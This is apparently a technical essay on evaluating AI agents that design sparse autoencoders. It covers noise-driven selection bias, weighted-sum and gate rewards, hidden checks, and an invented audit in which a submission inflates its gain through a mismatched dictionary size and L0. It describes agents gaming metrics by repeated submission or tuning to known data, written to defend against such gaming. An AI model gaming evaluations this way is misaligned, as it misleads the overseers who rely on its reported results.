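Luck could explain little of the Claude run's gain in F1, but it matters much more when the metric is noisy. If 100 variants are all as good as the current method and the agent scores each once, the best score will be about $2.5s$ above the average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single score. A normally distributed score is that high about once in 160 tries, so the highest of 100 scores usually comes close.

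For TPP with 50 latents removed, the average is 0.094 and $s$ is 0.021. The best variant would score about 0.147 by chance, an apparent gain of 56 percent even if none of the designs changed anything. The same search would produce an apparent gain of about 12 percent on SCR with 10 latents removed, 3 percent on ordinary single-latent probing, and less than 1 percent on sae-probes with five latents.

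The $3.93s$ threshold is too low for a variant that was selected for its score. If $s$ is exactly right, a single useless variant beats the baseline by that much about 0.3 percent of the time, but the best of 100 useless variants does so about 10 percent of the time.

Scoring the winner again with fresh seeds removes the bias, because the luck that helped it win the search doesn't carry over to the new scores. In the TPP example, the average of five fresh scores should be about 0.094, give or take 0.009. If the variant's true average were 0.147, the fresh scores would average close to that.

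Real searches mix luck with some real differences. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is on average

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

When $\tau$ is half of $s$, only a fifth of the gain is real.

Three details decide whether the fresh test works:

- The evaluator must retrain the SAE as well as rescore it, or a lucky training run will pass.
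- The test needs datasets that the agent hasn't used, because a design tuned to five datasets will keep its advantage on them under any seed.
- The evaluator shouldn't pick the best again from the fresh scores. Choosing among 10 useless finalists, each averaged over five seeds, would still produce an apparent TPP gain of about 15 percent.

Retesting with fresh seeds cannot rule out a real gain on the wrong score. Reconstruction error has so little noise that most gains on it will survive retesting, including those from absorption or mixing.

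### Weighted sums, gates and hidden checks

An evaluator can use several scores by adding them up, setting minimum standards, or keeping some tests secret. None of these papers reports training agents under any of these three arrangements, so what follows is inference from how the scores behave.

A weighted sum gives the agent a graded signal, but it also lets the agent make up for a failure with a large enough gain elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the SAEBench metrics at all, because the weights would be arbitrary and the metrics differ in scale and noise. For example, if TPP and explained variance were added with equal weight, TPP's noise of 0.021 would hide a real gain of 0.01 in explained variance.

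Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, provide a concrete example of a weighted sum. They feed an SAE pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject and compute

$$\text{score} = C + I - 0.25\,S$$

where $C$ measures how differently latents respond to the two stories, $I$ how far their response to the subject departs from the average, and $S$ is a sparsity penalty. They chose the weight of 0.25 to agree with SAEBench's auto-interpretability scores on 48 existing SAEs. With it, the two benchmarks ranked 77.3 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 75.5 percent at a weight of 1.

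The weight hardly matters for ranking existing SAEs, but it would matter a lot for an agent that can change L0, because a weight of 1 quadruples the penalty for each active latent. $C$ and $I$ depend only on the latent that responds most strongly, so an agent might raise both without improving the rest of the dictionary.

Gates, which are pass-or-fail standards, prevent this kind of trade. A score that is necessary but not sufficient works better as a gate than as a target. With a gate on reconstruction, the SAE must reconstruct well enough, but improving further adds nothing to the reward. The limit still needs to be chosen carefully, because it can decide which SAEs pass. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka's reconstruction error was about 20 percent above BatchTopK's, so a gate that allowed 10 percent more error than BatchTopK would exclude it, while one that allowed 25 percent would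 let it in.

An agent has no reason to do better than a gate requires, and it may pass by luck. Suppose the limit for absorption is 0.10, the metric's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a design's true score is 0.12. The design passes a single test about 2 percent of the time, but an agent that can submit it 100 times has a 90 percent chance of passing at least once. The evaluator should limit submissions and average the scores from several seeds.

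An agent can't easily tune its SAE to a hidden check, because it has never seen the concepts being tested. The SAEBench code is public, so the evaluator has to hide the concepts and data instead. Each result still reveals a little about them, and if the evaluator repeatedly keeps the agents with the best hidden scores, the hidden check becomes part of the reward. Secrecy can also waste compute, because an agent that doesn't know why it failed may repeat the same mistake.

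The most defensible design requires each candidate to meet a threshold for reconstruction error at a fixed L0 and width. During the search, the agent is rewarded for recovering known features in artificial data, as in the Claude run. For finalists, the reward is the improvement on sae-probes over a null baseline on a real model, and each finalist must also pass a test for absorption on unseen concepts, which is hidden from the agent.

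### An audit of one submission

In this invented submission, an agent reports a new encoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that cuts reconstruction error by 12 percent at an L0 of 200. Explained variance is 0.868, compared with 0.850 for BatchTopK. The evaluator goes through the checks in order and stops at the first failure.

| Check | BatchTopK | Submission | Grounds for rejection | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
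| 1. Explained variance after retraining both at L0 200 and 32,768 latents | 0.850 | 0.862 | No gain remains | 6.5 |
| 2. Explained variance over three seeds | 0.850 | 0.860 | Gain below 0.002 | 14.5 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent, same SAEs | 0.760 | 0.766 | More than 0.005 below BatchTopK | included |
| 3. sae-probes gain over a frozen encoder | 0.105 | 0.108 | More than 0.006 below BatchTopK | 19.5 |
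| 4. Absorption | 0.20 | 0.31 | More than 0.045 above BatchTopK | 3 |
| Dead latents; latents firing on over 10% of tokens | 2%; 38 | 2%; 41 | A large unexplained change | included |
| 5. Another layer and another model | – | not run | Gain disappears or absorption rises in either | 48 |

In the first check, the evaluator finds that the SAE has a second, smaller dictionary, which brings its total to 40,960 latents, and that its L0 is 212 on the evaluator's own tokens. Matching dictionary size and L0 cuts the claimed improvement from 12 percent to 8 percent. With fresh seeds it falls to 7 percent, still far outside the noise. The cutoffs in checks 2 to 4 are $2.3s$, where $s$ is an invented standard deviation: 0.001 for explained variance, 0.002 for sae-probes and 0.02 for absorption.

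The submission also passes the null baseline. Its advantage of 0.003 there is too small to count as an improvement but is no reason to reject the submission.

The submission fails the absorption test. Its score is 0.11 higher than BatchTopK's, more than twice the cutoff, although its firing rates look normal. Absorption may also explain the better reconstruction, since it frees some of the 200 active latents to represent something else. The evaluator can confirm the result by repeating the test on families of concepts that the agent hasn't seen. The evaluator tells the agent only that the submission failed.

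The four checks take about 44 GPU-hours. This assumes Chanin's figures of three hours on an H100 to train each SAE on 300 million tokens and up to 15 minutes for each reconstruction or probing evaluation. The absorption test takes 26 minutes per SAE after a 33-minute setup, which Karvonen and colleagues measured on a slower GPU and a narrower SAE. About half of the time goes to training and evaluating the BatchTopK baseline, which the evaluator can reuse for later submissions. An evaluator short of compute could run the absorption check before the null baseline, because the absorption check needs no new training. That order would have saved 19.5 hours in this case.

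A revised version might bring absorption back to 0.20 and keep explained variance at 0.855. The last check would then train both methods with three seeds on another layer and on a second small model, using about 92 GPU-hours in total. If the gain disappeared in either setting, the evaluator would reject the claim of a general improvement, though the method could still be useful for layer 12.
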